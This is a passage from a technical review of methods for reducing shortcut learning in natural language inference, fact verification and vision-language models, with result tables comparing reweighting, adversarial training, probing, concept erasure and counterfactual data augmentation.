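| Method | Source of the scores | FEVER | Symmetric |
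|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 83.1% (−2.9) | 64.0% (+7.5) |
| | Rerun | 80.5% (−4.7) | 65.1% (+8.6) |
| Product of experts, claim-only bias model | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.5% (+0.5) | 66.3% (+9.8) |
| | Rerun | 84.4% (−0.8) | 64.3% (+7.8) |
| Product of experts, weak learner | Sanh and colleagues | 82.0% (−3.6) | 60.0% (+4.8) |
| | Rerun | 80.1% (−5.1) | 62.7% (+6.2) |
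| Mixed loss, weak learner | Sanh and colleagues | 85.3% (−0.3) | 57.9% (+2.7) |
| | Rerun | 85.3% (+0.1) | 62.6% (+6.0) |

The 86.5% for product of experts is probably a misprint for 84.5%, the figure Sanh and colleagues quote for the same experiment. The rerun also came very close to 84.5%. If 86.5% is a misprint, the method lost 1.5 points on FEVER instead of gaining half a point.

In Sanh and colleagues' own experiments, their mixed loss recovered nearly all the FEVER accuracy but lost almost half of the gain on the symmetric set. In the rerun it kept all of that gain, within the variation between runs. Modarressi and colleagues did better still by using the mixed loss with a claim-only bias model in place of the weak learner. The resulting model scored 86.1% on FEVER and 65.2% on the symmetric set, beating ordinary BERT by 0.9 and 8.7 points.

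That version was a comparison for their main proposal, which builds on the finding that BERT and a bias model often get the same example right by relying on different words. The proposal discounts an example only to the extent that the two models rely on the same words. This raised the symmetric score to 67.0% but lowered the FEVER score to 85.5%. With a standard deviation of about two points between runs, six runs of each version aren't enough to establish that the extra step helps.

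### Several shortcuts at once

Real training data contain more than one shortcut, and a model that gives up one can turn to another. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) tests this with bias models for word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length. The reweighting in this experiment multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. The "misleading hypotheses" are MNLI examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer:

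| Training | MNLI | HANS | Misleading hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 63.8% | 73.9% |
| Reweighted for overlap | 84.2% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| Reweighted for hypothesis-only cues | 84.3% | 65.7% | 74.7% |
| Reweighted for length | 80.3% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| All three weights multiplied | 84.0% | 54.6% | 71.7% |
| All three bias models in one product | 81.2% | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| Three separately reweighted models combined | 84.5% | 72.5% | 73.9% |

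Reweighting for overlap made the model worse at resisting misleading hypotheses, and reweighting for length made it much worse on HANS. Correcting for all three shortcuts in one model gave worse results on both challenge sets than correcting for none, probably because the discounts multiply. If three bias models each assign the correct label a probability of 70%, the example keeps only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of its weight, even though no single shortcut solves it reliably.

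Training three models separately and combining their answers worked best, but took three times the compute. Combining models usually improves accuracy anyway, so debiasing may not account for all of the gain.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with two shortcuts. A BERT model debiased only against hypothesis-only cues did slightly worse on HANS than ordinary BERT. When they used bias models for both hypothesis-only cues and word overlap, product of experts improved accuracy by 1.1 points on MNLI's hard examples and by 6.2 on HANS, with almost no loss on ordinary MNLI. Both bias models predicted the label fairly well, which may matter. The length model in the other study was right only 41% of the time, so discounting the examples it solved may have removed useful training without removing much of a shortcut.

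Some researchers have also tested debiased models on other NLI datasets, where the old shortcuts matter less. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that BERT trained on SNLI with debiased focal loss did better than ordinary BERT on ten datasets, by 0.7 to 1.7 points, but they chose the strength of debiasing separately for each dataset, using some of its labelled examples. In a similar experiment by Sanh and colleagues, product of experts gained 4.4 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lost six points on a broad diagnostic test of language understanding.

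### Larger models

Research on these methods has long relied on small models. Li and colleagues used BERT in 2025, and state that their method is meant for models of that type. The method masks the words that most influence a prediction, and does so more often in examples that those words alone can solve. It trains the model to make similar predictions with and without them. The model scored 84.5% on MNLI, the same as ordinary BERT, and 68.6% on HANS, where ordinary BERT scored 62.4%. Confidence regularisation had achieved about the same results five years earlier.

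One obstacle is practical. Companies that let customers fine-tune their closed models generally don't let them change the loss, and all the methods in this family except simple forms of reweighting depend on doing so. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, therefore changed the choice of training examples instead. They first measured what ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples did to two such models:

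| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Difficult NLI sets before | Difficult NLI sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0% | 92.5% | 64.8% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4% | 92.6% | 76.9% | 65.9% |

Fine-tuning reversed the tradeoff, raising accuracy on the familiar test and lowering it elsewhere. The models had presumably learned some shortcuts that work on SNLI, although they could also have lost abilities that the difficult sets require.

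The closest Stacey and colleagues could come to discounting was replacing some random training examples with ones the fine-tuned model had got wrong. GPT-4o-mini's average score on the difficult sets barely changed, going from 59.6% to 59.4%, though it gained nearly seven points on one set and lost nearly five on another. This isn't a strong test of discounting methods in general, because most of the easy examples kept their full influence, and examples that a good model gets wrong are more likely to be mislabelled.

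Using a larger model helped much more than most debiasing methods have. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, scored 11 points higher on the difficult sets than the best BERT-style model trained on all of SNLI. Stacey and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the older models as baselines.

Larger models still follow shortcuts when several suggest the same answer. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, built NLI examples with five cues for entailment, including shared words, a short hypothesis and a word such as "might". Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, scored 86.3% on MNLI and 76.2% on HANS, but 68.6% with three of the cues and 53.2% with all five. GPT-5.1 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4% with all five cues and extended reasoning.

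The labels may make the problem look worse than it is. In a third of the examples, the premise gives a person a name such as Alex or Morgan and the hypothesis calls the person "he". Sun and colleagues label these neutral because the premise doesn't establish that the person is a man, but many readers would accept "he" and answer "entailment". A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 67%. The models scored lower than that and made more mistakes on contradictions than on entailments, so the cues probably misled them to some extent.

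Sun and colleagues tested four ways of correcting for bias without retraining, such as adjusting a model's label probabilities so that it doesn't favour one label across a batch. The best raised Qwen3's score with five cues from 53.2% to only 54.8%, and its MNLI score from 86.3% to 87.9%. These corrections didn't lower accuracy, but they did little about the shortcuts, and they don't show how product of experts or confidence regularisation would affect a model of that size.

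## Removing the shortcut from a model's internal representations

Other methods are meant to remove the shortcut from inside the model. A neural network turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from those numbers. If the representation contained no trace of the shortcut, the model couldn't use it. These traces are hard to remove, but a model can stop using a shortcut even when its representations still contain traces of it.

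### Training against an adversary

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, applied adversarial training to InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately before a classifier combines them. They added a second classifier, the adversary, which receives only the hypothesis representation and tries to predict the NLI label. If it succeeds, the representation contains a hypothesis-only shortcut. The training objective has two terms:

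L = L_NLI + λ_Loss × L_Adv

L_NLI is the main classifier's loss and L_Adv is the adversary's. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −λ_Enc, in the backward pass. Training therefore improves the adversary's predictions of the label while pushing the encoder to make them worse. In effect, the encoder minimises L_NLI − λ × L_Adv, where λ is λ_Loss × λ_Enc. A larger λ hides more of the label from the adversary, but the encoder may discard information that the main classifier needs.

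How much information the encoder has to discard depends on whether the shortcut is separate from the evidence. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial dataset in which a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also has the letter "c" added to the end. An ordinary model learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% on a test without it. A model trained with a strong enough adversary scored 100%, because the encoder could drop the "c" and keep the first letter.

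Real shortcuts are harder to separate from evidence. In SNLI, 88% of hypotheses with the word "sleeping" are contradictions, but a model also needs that word to check the hypothesis against the premise. The adversary and the main classifier receive the same representation, so the encoder can't remove the word for one and keep it for the other.

### Accuracy on SNLI and other datasets

Belinkov and colleagues also tried a variant without a separate adversary. It replaces some training premises with random ones and reverses the gradient to the hypothesis encoder on those examples, which penalises the encoder if the model can still predict the original label.

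| Training | SNLI | SNLI hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| Adversary | 83.6% | 66.3% |
| Random premises | 78.3% | 55.6% |

The adversary reduced accuracy on SNLI by less than a point overall, but by more on the hard examples, where giving up the shortcut should have helped. These examples are about a third of the test set, so they account for nearly all of the loss. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the hard examples may still contain biases, and mention a reviewer's alternative explanation that the encoder lost information about the hypothesis in general.

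They then tested the SNLI-trained models on other datasets, choosing the strength of the debiasing separately for each. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of the 12 test sets, but accuracy on SNLI fell by an average of 1.1 points. Eight of the gains were under two points. The largest was on Semantic Proto-Roles, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.0%, but always giving the most common label would score 65.4%. Training with random premises raised accuracy there to exactly 65.4%, so that model may have been giving the same label every time.

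A stronger adversary increased some of the gains. On SICK, a small dataset with three labels, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, but it fell by 1.8 points on SNLI and by 4.2 points on SNLI's hard examples. Since 25.6% is worse than random guessing, some of the improvement on SICK could come from a change in which labels the model predicts most often.

### What a new classifier can recover

The adversary predicted the label poorly by the end of training. To check whether this meant the shortcut was gone, Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis representations. The new classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model.

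Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same problem when they used adversarial training to remove the race of a tweet's author from a sentiment classifier's representations. The adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, about chance, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. Race could be predicted with 64.5% accuracy without adversarial training, so the training removed only some of the information. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

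This probably happens because the encoder and the adversary change together. The encoder only has to produce representations that the current adversary misclassifies, and it can do so by rearranging the information instead of removing it. Once the encoder stops changing, a new classifier can learn the final arrangement.

Some of the shortcut also comes from outside the NLI training. A classifier trained on hypothesis representations from an encoder with random weights scored 63.3%, far above chance. The encoder still received pretrained word embeddings, which Belinkov and colleagues did not update during adversarial training. Only the random-premise method, at strong settings, lowered the classifier's score below 63.3%, and doing so greatly reduced NLI accuracy.

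### Comparing an adversary with simpler remedies

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, compared adversarial training with deleting biased examples. They searched SNLI hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that usually go with one label. For example, 97.5% of hypotheses in which "dog" comes shortly before "sleeping" are contradictions. In their easy test examples every such pattern suggests the correct label, and in the hard ones every pattern suggests a wrong label. InferSent's scores were:

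| Training | All of SNLI | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Biased examples deleted | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| Same number of examples, chosen at random | 83.5% | 96.9% | 56.6% |
| More weight on unbiased examples | 84.1% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Adversary, with weights based on the patterns | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, adjusting the weights during training | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

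Deleting biased examples lowers accuracy partly because it leaves less training data, and deleting a random subset of the same size measures that part of the loss. Removing a random third of the data lowered overall accuracy by 1.0 point, while removing a biased third lowered it by 1.6 points. When Liu and colleagues deleted more than half the data, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, 1.7 of which came from having less data.

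The adversary by itself gained one point on the hard examples but lost 2.9 points overall. Giving more weight to unbiased examples, with no adversary, worked better. Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversary disrupts how the model encodes hypotheses that contain no shortcut. Combining the adversary with adjustable weights produced the best score on the hard examples, but accuracy on the easy ones fell by 19 points.

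This kind of adversary also requires a separate representation of the hypothesis. BERT processes the premise and hypothesis together, so later researchers mostly debiased it by other means and then examined what its representations still contained.

### Probing debiased models

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) examined BERT models debiased with product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation. They froze each model and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict a property of the input from the model's representation. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negative words, and another predicted whether every word in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Half the examples had the property, so guessing would score 50%.

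They also measured how easily the probe learned. They trained it on 2% of the data, recorded its log loss on the next portion, added that portion to the training data and repeated the process. The total loss is the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels using the probe's predictions. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe (one per label) divided by this total. A compression of 3.48 means 0.29 bits per label, and 5.24 means 0.19.

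The table compares ordinary BERT with a model trained with debiased focal loss. The challenge sets are SNLI's hard examples, the HANS pairs that rearrange the premise's words and don't follow from it, and the symmetric FEVER test:

| Dataset and property | Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, negation | Ordinary | 3.48 | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| | Debiased | 5.24 | 95.4% | 82.9% |
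| MNLI, word overlap | Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| | Debiased | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| FEVER, negation | Ordinary | 2.97 | 85.0% | 56.0% |
| | Debiased | 3.31 | 87.7% | 62.2% |

The debiased models resisted the shortcut better, yet the probe could extract it more easily. Strengthening debiased focal loss on MNLI increased compression further. But two methods lowered compression for word overlap on SNLI, and product of experts barely changed compression on FEVER (3.00 compared with 2.97). Across methods, compression and improvement on the challenge set were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison included only six to eight models.

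Because negation is correlated with contradiction, a probe might detect negation just from the model's answer. Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the analysis separately for each label and found the same trends, so this correlation doesn't explain the results.

### How a model can encode a shortcut without using it

Suppose a representation contains two numbers, *n* for whether the hypothesis has a negation and *e* for the result of comparing the hypothesis with the premise. The final layer scores contradiction as *an* + *be*. If debiasing sets *a* to zero, negation affects the score only through the comparison, but a probe can still read *n* perfectly. Similarly, in language models, a circuit that responds to suggested answers can remain after consistency training.

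This explains why the information can remain, but not why it becomes easier to extract. One possible reason is that the debiasing methods give the model a new use for it. To match the softened targets of confidence regularisation, for example, a model has to recognise the examples that the shortcut can solve. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also found that the three kinds of debiasing usually made shortcuts easier to extract. The paper argues that these methods only change how likely each label is when the shortcut is present, and that this is why ordinary accuracy falls. Its results don't fully support the second claim, because on MNLI confidence regularisation had the highest compression for all three properties tested but no loss of accuracy.

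Lyu and colleagues also showed that debiasing doesn't have to make a shortcut easier to extract. Their method trains BERT to give similar representations to examples with the same label and different ones to examples with different labels. It uses same-label examples that a bias model confidently gets wrong, and different-label examples that the bias model represents almost identically. Accuracy stayed at 84.2% on MNLI and rose from 61.2% to 68.3% on HANS. The negation probe's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.3%, so the model still encoded most of the information.

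That isn't necessarily a fault, because a model has to process a word such as "not" to understand the hypothesis. The probe doesn't show whether the model uses the word as a reason to answer "contradiction".

### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models on data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense couldn't help these models choose a label, but a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, nearly as often as it could with models trained on mixed tenses. In a separate comparison, replacing pretrained word embeddings with random ones lowered the accuracy of one such probe from 82% to 61%. Much of what a probe finds may therefore come from the embeddings and have nothing to do with how the model performs its task.

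Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's representations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT's word predictions this way in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the direction the probe used from the representation, and repeated this until no new linear probe did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

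A probe could identify where phrases began with 85% accuracy, but removing that information from BERT's final representation left its word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, compared with 90% for the control. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't predict how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which the intervention didn't change.

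By this standard, Mendelson and Belinkov's probes don't show that debiased models still follow the shortcut. Better scores on challenge sets are more direct evidence that the models follow it less, although they could also come from over-correction.

### The cost of complete erasure

Fully erasing a shortcut can reduce accuracy more than ignoring it. Suppose half of all claims contain a negative phrase, and 80% of these are refuted, compared with 20% of the others. If a representation is statistically independent of the phrase, a model using only that representation must answer "refuted" equally often in both groups. If that share is *p*, the error rate is at least |0.8 − *p*| in one group and |0.2 − *p*| in the other, which averages at least 30%. Accuracy on these claims therefore can't exceed 70%, even if the evidence is sufficient to classify every one correctly. A model that encoded the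 phrase but answered only from the evidence could score 100%.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also note, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, that no method can both fully erase a concept and fully keep information that is statistically entangled with it. They train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept, and a decoder that reconstructs the original representation from that output and the concept's value. The reconstruction objective encourages the encoder to keep everything else.

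The new method was tested on short biographies, erasing gender while preserving the ability to predict a person's profession. After erasure in BERT, new classifiers identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, and profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, the previous best method preserved 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it could use profession labels. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the new method kept profession accuracy at 76% and reduced gender accuracy to 57%. Some of the accuracy lost in earlier work therefore came from the erasure method, not from the entanglement of gender and profession.

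Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), who developed that earlier method, found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that erasure preserves more task accuracy in more capable language models, whose representations separate concepts better. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a method that protects the representation's covariance with the task label. This method tends to preserve accuracy better when the task and the erased concept are strongly correlated, as a shortcut and its label are, but it guarantees only that a linear classifier can't recover the concept.

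Testing whether knowledge has been erased from a language model raises a similar problem. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) measures accuracy on questions about an erased concept, on related topics and on a general knowledge test, and checks whether a little further training brings the concept back. Erasure methods lowered accuracy on the concept much more when the model had to write an answer than when it chose from four options, so a model may still recognise a fact it can no longer produce.

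## Changing the training data so that the shortcut stops working

Another way to debias a model is to keep the training procedure the same and change the examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. One method is to add counterfactual pairs by copying existing examples and making the smallest edit that changes the label. For example, if a premise puts students in a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" follows from it, and changing that sentence to "Students are on the soccer field" makes it contradict the premise.

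In fact verification, researchers can keep the claim and add contrastive evidence, a nearly identical passage that changes the verdict. For example, an older version of a Wikipedia sentence gives total Prius sales of 4.7 million, which supports the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million. A later version gives 5.264 million, which refutes the claim.

The remaining option is filtering, which deletes examples that a weak model solves. If a hypothesis-only model labels a pair correctly because the hypothesis contains "not", the filter drops that pair.

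All three work even on closed models whose owners let customers supply training data but not change the loss.

### Counterfactual pairs in NLI

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs. Workers rewrote each hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, keeping the premise fixed, and then rewrote each premise in the same way, keeping the hypothesis fixed. This added four new pairs for each original. Three of the five pairs share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a model can't predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

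The edits weakened the shortcut. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI when trained on about 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% when trained on a same-sized mix of originals and edits. When trained only on edits, it scored 32.4%, slightly worse than always predicting the most common label.

BERT, which saw both sentences, had these scores:

| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
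|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 ordinary pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same pairs and 6,664 edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| About 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the amount of training data held equal, using edited pairs instead of new ones lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on SNLI and raised it by 20 points on edited premises. But adding the edited pairs to the original 1,666 raised SNLI accuracy slightly. The 4.3-point gap arose because the same number of new pairs would have raised it more.

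Over-correction can't explain the whole gain. In the edited-premise test, the hypothesis's original label is always wrong, so a model that recognised and avoided that label would score 50% by guessing between the other two. BERT scored well above that without losing its accuracy on the original pairs.

Kaushik and colleagues got better results with film reviews. With training sets of equal size, training on edited reviews lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.2% to 88.5% but raised it by four to five points on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter. When they added 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones, accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 93.2%, while accuracy on edited reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9%.

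### Why narrow edits teach narrow lessons

The NLI edits were less useful on unfamiliar text. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same edited dataset and tested it on MNLI. The model did better than one trained only on the 1,666 originals, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs.

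This may be partly because small edits add little new language. The edited dataset contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

The edits even seemed to strengthen one shortcut, the reliance on negation words. Huang and colleagues tested the models on MNLI hypotheses with "and false is not true" added, which introduces a negation without changing the label. The model trained with the edits did worse on this test than the model trained on the originals alone.

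Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely cause. Hypotheses with a negation were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the original pairs. Workers asked to make a sentence false had again used "not". On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

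Joshi and He also explain why an edit can teach a model to ignore real evidence. Suppose a premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", which a worker turns into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears once with each label, so only the verb predicts the label. The edit is meant to stop the model from relying on irrelevant words such as "near", but it can also teach the model to ignore "two", which it would need if another hypothesis mentioned three children.

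Balancing the data to disable a shortcut also disables any genuine evidence the workers left unedited. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that edits covering too little of the real evidence can produce a worse result than no edits.

They then tested this with RoBERTa, using 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind. A model trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. But it did worse than the other model on different kinds of edits, scoring 67.8% compared with 75.2% on edits that replace words, and 55.0% compared with 69.3% on edits that change a negation.

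Using more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI, but the advantage over ordinary data disappeared once the training set grew beyond about 2,000 examples. With the full edited dataset, BERT did about as well on MNLI as with ordinary pairs (60.2% versus 59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse (70.0% versus 73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that stronger models already learn from the rarer kinds of evidence in ordinary data, so they gain less from the edits.

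Larger rewrites may avoid some of this narrowness. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data for sentiment classifiers than careful human edits. It is still unclear whether freer rewrites help in NLI, where they make it harder to be sure of the new label.

### Contrastive evidence for fact checking

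Wikipedia's edit history contains many natural examples of evidence that changes. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used this history to build a dataset called VitaminC. They collected about 200 million revisions and trained a classifier to pick out those likely to change a fact. Annotators examined about 305,000 of the selected sentences and confirmed a factual change in 107,000.

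For each revision, writers produced one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. Where a direct contradiction wasn't possible, they used the label "not enough information". They also avoided copying exact phrases and numbers, so that word overlap wouldn't signal a supported claim. The revisions yielded 325,724 claim-evidence pairs, and annotators made another 163,180 by rewriting evidence from FEVER.

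The table shows results for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The last column is the percentage of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence:

| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.6% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| VitaminC only | 74.6% | 90.2% | 84.1% |

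Adding VitaminC to the training data made the model depend much more on the evidence and lowered its FEVER score by less than a point. Adding MNLI instead had a much smaller effect, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more data. A larger version of ALBERT lost 0.4 points on FEVER and gained 7.7 on the symmetric set. But the model trained without FEVER examples lost 20 points on FEVER, so it is important to keep the ordinary examples in the training data.

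The symmetric set is a favourable test for VitaminC, because annotators made a third of its training pairs the same way. On claims that competition teams had written to defeat FEVER models, ALBERT improved less, from 62.0% to 68.8%.

*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) generates contrastive pairs automatically. It starts with a claim that the evidence supports, such as one that filming of *Little Miss Sunshine* took over 30 days. A language model rewrites the claim to say "less than 10 days", which the evidence refutes. If the rewrite replaces no more than three words, a program looks for the original words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there. The new evidence refutes the old claim and supports the new one, which gives four claim-evidence pairs arranged as in the symmetric test.

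BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.3% on FEVER and rose from 58.8% to 68.9% on the symmetric set. Most of the gain came from showing the model the same claim with different evidence. Using only those additional pairs gave 67.1% on the symmetric set and 85.9% on FEVER, while using only the new claims with the original evidence gave 61.0% and 85.7%.

In the same experiment, product of experts scored 65.3% on the symmetric set and 86.5% on FEVER. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported the same FEVER score. Other results had made their figure look like a misprint, but given this match, it may have been right.

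CrossAug had a clearer advantage when training data were scarce. With only 1% of FEVER, about 2,400 examples before augmentation, it did better on the symmetric set than ordinary BERT trained on all of FEVER. Product of experts helped little with the same 1%. With the full data, CrossAug gained only two to three points on two other fact-checking tests, and product of experts did better on one of them. Some of CrossAug's ten-point gain on the symmetric set may therefore come from how closely its generated pairs resemble that test.

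### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

A cheaper approach is to train a model as usual and then fine-tune it briefly on examples where the shortcut fails. Thorne and Vlachos did this with about 700 symmetric examples, less than 1% of the size of FEVER, and tested the models on separate symmetric examples:

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
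| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER, then symmetric examples | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Both datasets mixed from the start | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

Fine-tuning on symmetric examples raised BERT's symmetric score by 12 points but lowered its FEVER score by eight. The drop is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what a model learned from old ones. Thorne and Vlachos attribute it to the lack of symmetric examples labelled "not enough information". If a third of the FEVER test claims have that label, forgetting how to recognise a quarter of them would account for the whole loss.

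Elastic weight consolidation limits forgetting by making it costly to change the parameters that matter most to the original task. The loss during fine-tuning is

L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σ*ᵢ* (λ/2) F*ᵢᵢ* (θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*\*)²

L_FT is the ordinary loss on the new examples, θ*ᵢ*\* is the value of parameter *i* before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F*ᵢᵢ* is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to that parameter. Thorne and Vlachos estimate it by squaring the gradients on a sample of examples. If one parameter has 100 times the Fisher information of another, moving it by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the other by 1.

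For BERT, the penalty recovered 3.4 of the eight points lost on FEVER but lowered the score on the symmetric set by two points. A penalty that treated all parameters equally recovered only 1.1 points.

Mixing the two datasets from the start avoided forgetting altogether. Thorne and Vlachos call the gains modest and attribute this to FEVER diluting the few symmetric examples. BERT's four-point gain was modest, but RoBERTa gained almost nine points without losing any accuracy on FEVER. So at least for RoBERTa, most of the loss from fine-tuning seems to come from forgetting, rather than being an unavoidable result of relying less on the shortcut.

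A test of antonyms, in which every example is a contradiction, shows how badly this kind of fine-tuning can fail. An older model, ESIM, became nearly perfect on the test by learning to answer "contradiction" to everything, and its accuracy on MNLI fell almost to chance. When fine-tuned with a suitable penalty, it did as well on the antonyms and lost less accuracy on MNLI.

### Misleading images

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar tradeoff in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and selected those where a misleading cue seemed responsible. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to answer that it is raining in a sunny picture. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 such cues, each with one real image and ten generated ones.

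They fine-tuned two open models on generated images for some of the cues and tested them on real images with other cues, as well as on ordinary questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary images | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
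| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Mixing in ordinary images recovered about half the lost accuracy and kept more than two thirds of the gain. Yang and colleagues also replaced ordinary images with misleading ones a fifth at a time. As the share of misleading images grew, accuracy rose where the cue was misleading and fell elsewhere.

They suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had depended on shortcuts. It is at least as plausible that the models over-corrected. In every misleading training image, the answer that the cue suggests is wrong, so a model can do well on those images by learning to reject that answer.

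A model that always rejected the tempting answer and guessed among the rest would score roughly 75% on SpuriVerse, close to the fine-tuned models' 78% and 80%. This estimate assumes that every question has either two or four options, in which case the random-guessing score of 40.7% implies that about 63% have two. Such a model would also fail on ordinary questions where the tempting answer is right. A test in which the same cues point to correct answers would help to show whether the fine-tuned models are using this strategy.

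A prompt warning the model about misleading features helped less but barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 80.5% to 78.6%. Qwen's accuracy rose 14 points on the misleading images and did not fall on the ordinary ones.

### Filtering and the case against full balance

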